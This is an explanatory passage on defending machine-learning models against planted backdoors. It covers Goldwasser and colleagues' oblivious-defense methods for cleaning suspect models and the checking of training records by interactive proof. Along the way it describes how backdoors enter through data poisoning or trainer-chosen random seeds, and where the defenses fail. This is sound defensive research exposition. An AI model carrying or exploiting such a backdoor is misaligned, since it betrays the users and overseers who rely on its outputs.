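A defender can remove some backdoors without searching for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The method adapts an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The chance that any of the three calls goes wrong is at most 45%, so most attempts are correct. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

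A defender with a suspect model aims to use it to produce a replacement that would be essentially the same whichever accurate model the adversary had supplied. The replacement then can't contain the adversary's choices. Producing it must take fewer resources than training a new model, or the defender would have no reason to use the suspect one.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for three classes of function. The first is yes-or-no functions on n random bits. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of parities, and the method requires every weight in the true function to be either zero or at least some size τ. If the suspect model and the true function are both close enough to the real labels, no weight differs between them by more than τ/3. A parity that belongs in the true function therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and one that doesn't belong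 has at most τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find all the parities with large weights by querying the model. Every model that is accurate enough gives the same list of parities, with or without a backdoor, so the defender keeps only the list and estimates the weights again from fresh labelled examples.

This class includes decision trees whose depth is at most the base-2 logarithm of n. The fastest known way to learn them from random examples takes more than polynomial time, whereas cleaning a suspect model takes polynomial time. However, the suspect model must be far more accurate than, for example, a spam filter that misses one message in a hundred. With 1,000 input bits, τ is about 0.002, and the theorem allows the model to be wrong on at most about one input in 36 million.

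For linear functions with numerical outputs, the defender can clean one answer at a time. To get a safe prediction at a point x*, they draw two other points that lie on a line with x*. Each point on its own is a random input, so the suspect model is probably accurate there, even if the adversary corrupted everything near x*. The defender draws a line through the model's two predictions, extends it to x*, repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. This needs no labelled examples, but it magnifies errors. With 100 input variables, the suspect model's predictions must usually be within 5 dollars of the correct value to guarantee an answer within 10,000 dollars of it. The adversary can still control where the answer falls within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the defender can use labelled examples to correct this bias. A similar method for polynomials uses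 more points on each line, and its errors grow much faster with the degree.

Choosing random points from across the whole input space matters because an adversary can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input. Goldwasser and colleagues note that data poisoning alone makes this possible. Randomised smoothing, an older defence, fails in that case because it averages a model's predictions on slightly altered copies of the input.

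Unlike the defences in the backdoor game, these guarantees hold even if the adversary picks the input, as a real spammer would. But the adversary must not control the distribution of inputs, and the defender must know that this distribution is uniform over the relevant space and that the true function is close to one of the three classes. Emails are not uniformly random strings, and nobody has shown that "spam" is close to a function in any of these classes.

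Defenders who can only query the model need some restriction of this kind. A 2009 theorem by Feldman implies that if the data can have any distribution, learning by querying a model is generally no faster than learning from random examples, even if the model answers every query correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

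Where the defence works, the defender doesn't need to know the rule, the key or even whether there was an adversary. Knowing that the training set was poisoned helps only with the method for yes-or-no functions, which needs fresh labelled examples from the true distribution. The defender then knows not to take those examples from the training set.

### Checking the training record

An outside trainer might give the defender a record of the dataset, the program and the random seed, and claim that they produced the delivered weights. The defender can check this by repeating the run, if they can reproduce the arithmetic exactly. The trainer can instead use an interactive proof, answering a series of questions that would expose a false claim, so that the defender doesn't have to repeat the whole run.

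A successful check confirms that the recorded training procedure, applied to the recorded data, produces these weights. The check would expose a trainer who had edited the weights afterwards or left part of the dataset out of the record. It doesn't confirm that the data was free of poison. If the dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a correctly trained model will learn a backdoor from them, and the certificate will still be accurate.

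In their earlier paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can also plant a backdoor just by choosing the random numbers used in training, even if the client verifies that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm. The client can prevent this by supplying the random numbers.

With that gap closed, and with starting weights the defender trusts, a verified record is more useful to a defender who knows about the poisoning, because it leaves the training data as the only way the secret could have got in. If the adversary controlled only the labels, an efficient algorithm must be able to learn the trigger rule, but this doesn't follow if the adversary also chose the inputs. Either way, the defender has the exact dataset that produced the model. Once someone catches a trigger, the defender can search the data for similar examples, remove them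 and repeat the run with the same seed to see whether the backdoor disappears.
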